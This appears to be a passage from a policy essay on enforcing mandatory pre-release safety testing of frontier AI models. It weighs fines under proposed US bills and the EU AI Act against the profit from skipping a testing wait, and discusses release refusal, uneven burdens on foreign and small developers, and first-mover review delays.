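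The penalty has to be larger than the profit from breaking the rule. In the illustration where profits halve every six months, a developer that skipped a 45-day wait while its rivals obeyed would gain about $210 million. The penalty of $1 million a day in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would come to at most $45 million for a single violation lasting 45 days, much less than the developer's gain.

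The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. That fine would deter the company from skipping the wait if it expected at least a 35 percent chance of paying the full amount.

Refusing release avoids the problem of setting a fine, because the developer can't sell the model at all. European drug firms finished far more children's trials when their sales to adults depended on doing so. But the regulator must be able to refuse release in time. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. If officials could rarely refuse release, developers would have little reason to prepare for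 it.

Mandatory testing will not always delay all developers equally. Foreign developers may not have to test, and smaller domestic ones may fall below the law's thresholds. A regulator can protect companies that comply by keeping untested models off its own market, but neither a mandate nor exclusivity can protect their sales abroad.

Waiting to release a model can also hurt some developers more than others. A large company can use an unreleased model for its own research, while a start-up may run short of cash. Lawmakers could apply the testing duty to internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, and pay for small companies' tests with public money.

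A mandate without a reward is hardest to defend when the first developer faces a longer review than its rivals. The first model with a new and dangerous ability may wait an extra month while officials work out how to test it, just as the first medical device of a new kind often waits longer. In the same illustration, that month would cost the developer about $140 million, and rivals would then get a faster review because the tests would already exist. More staff and published test methods would shorten the wait. Rivals could also pay a share of the first developer's testing costs, as pesticide makers do, though that would not replace its lost sales.
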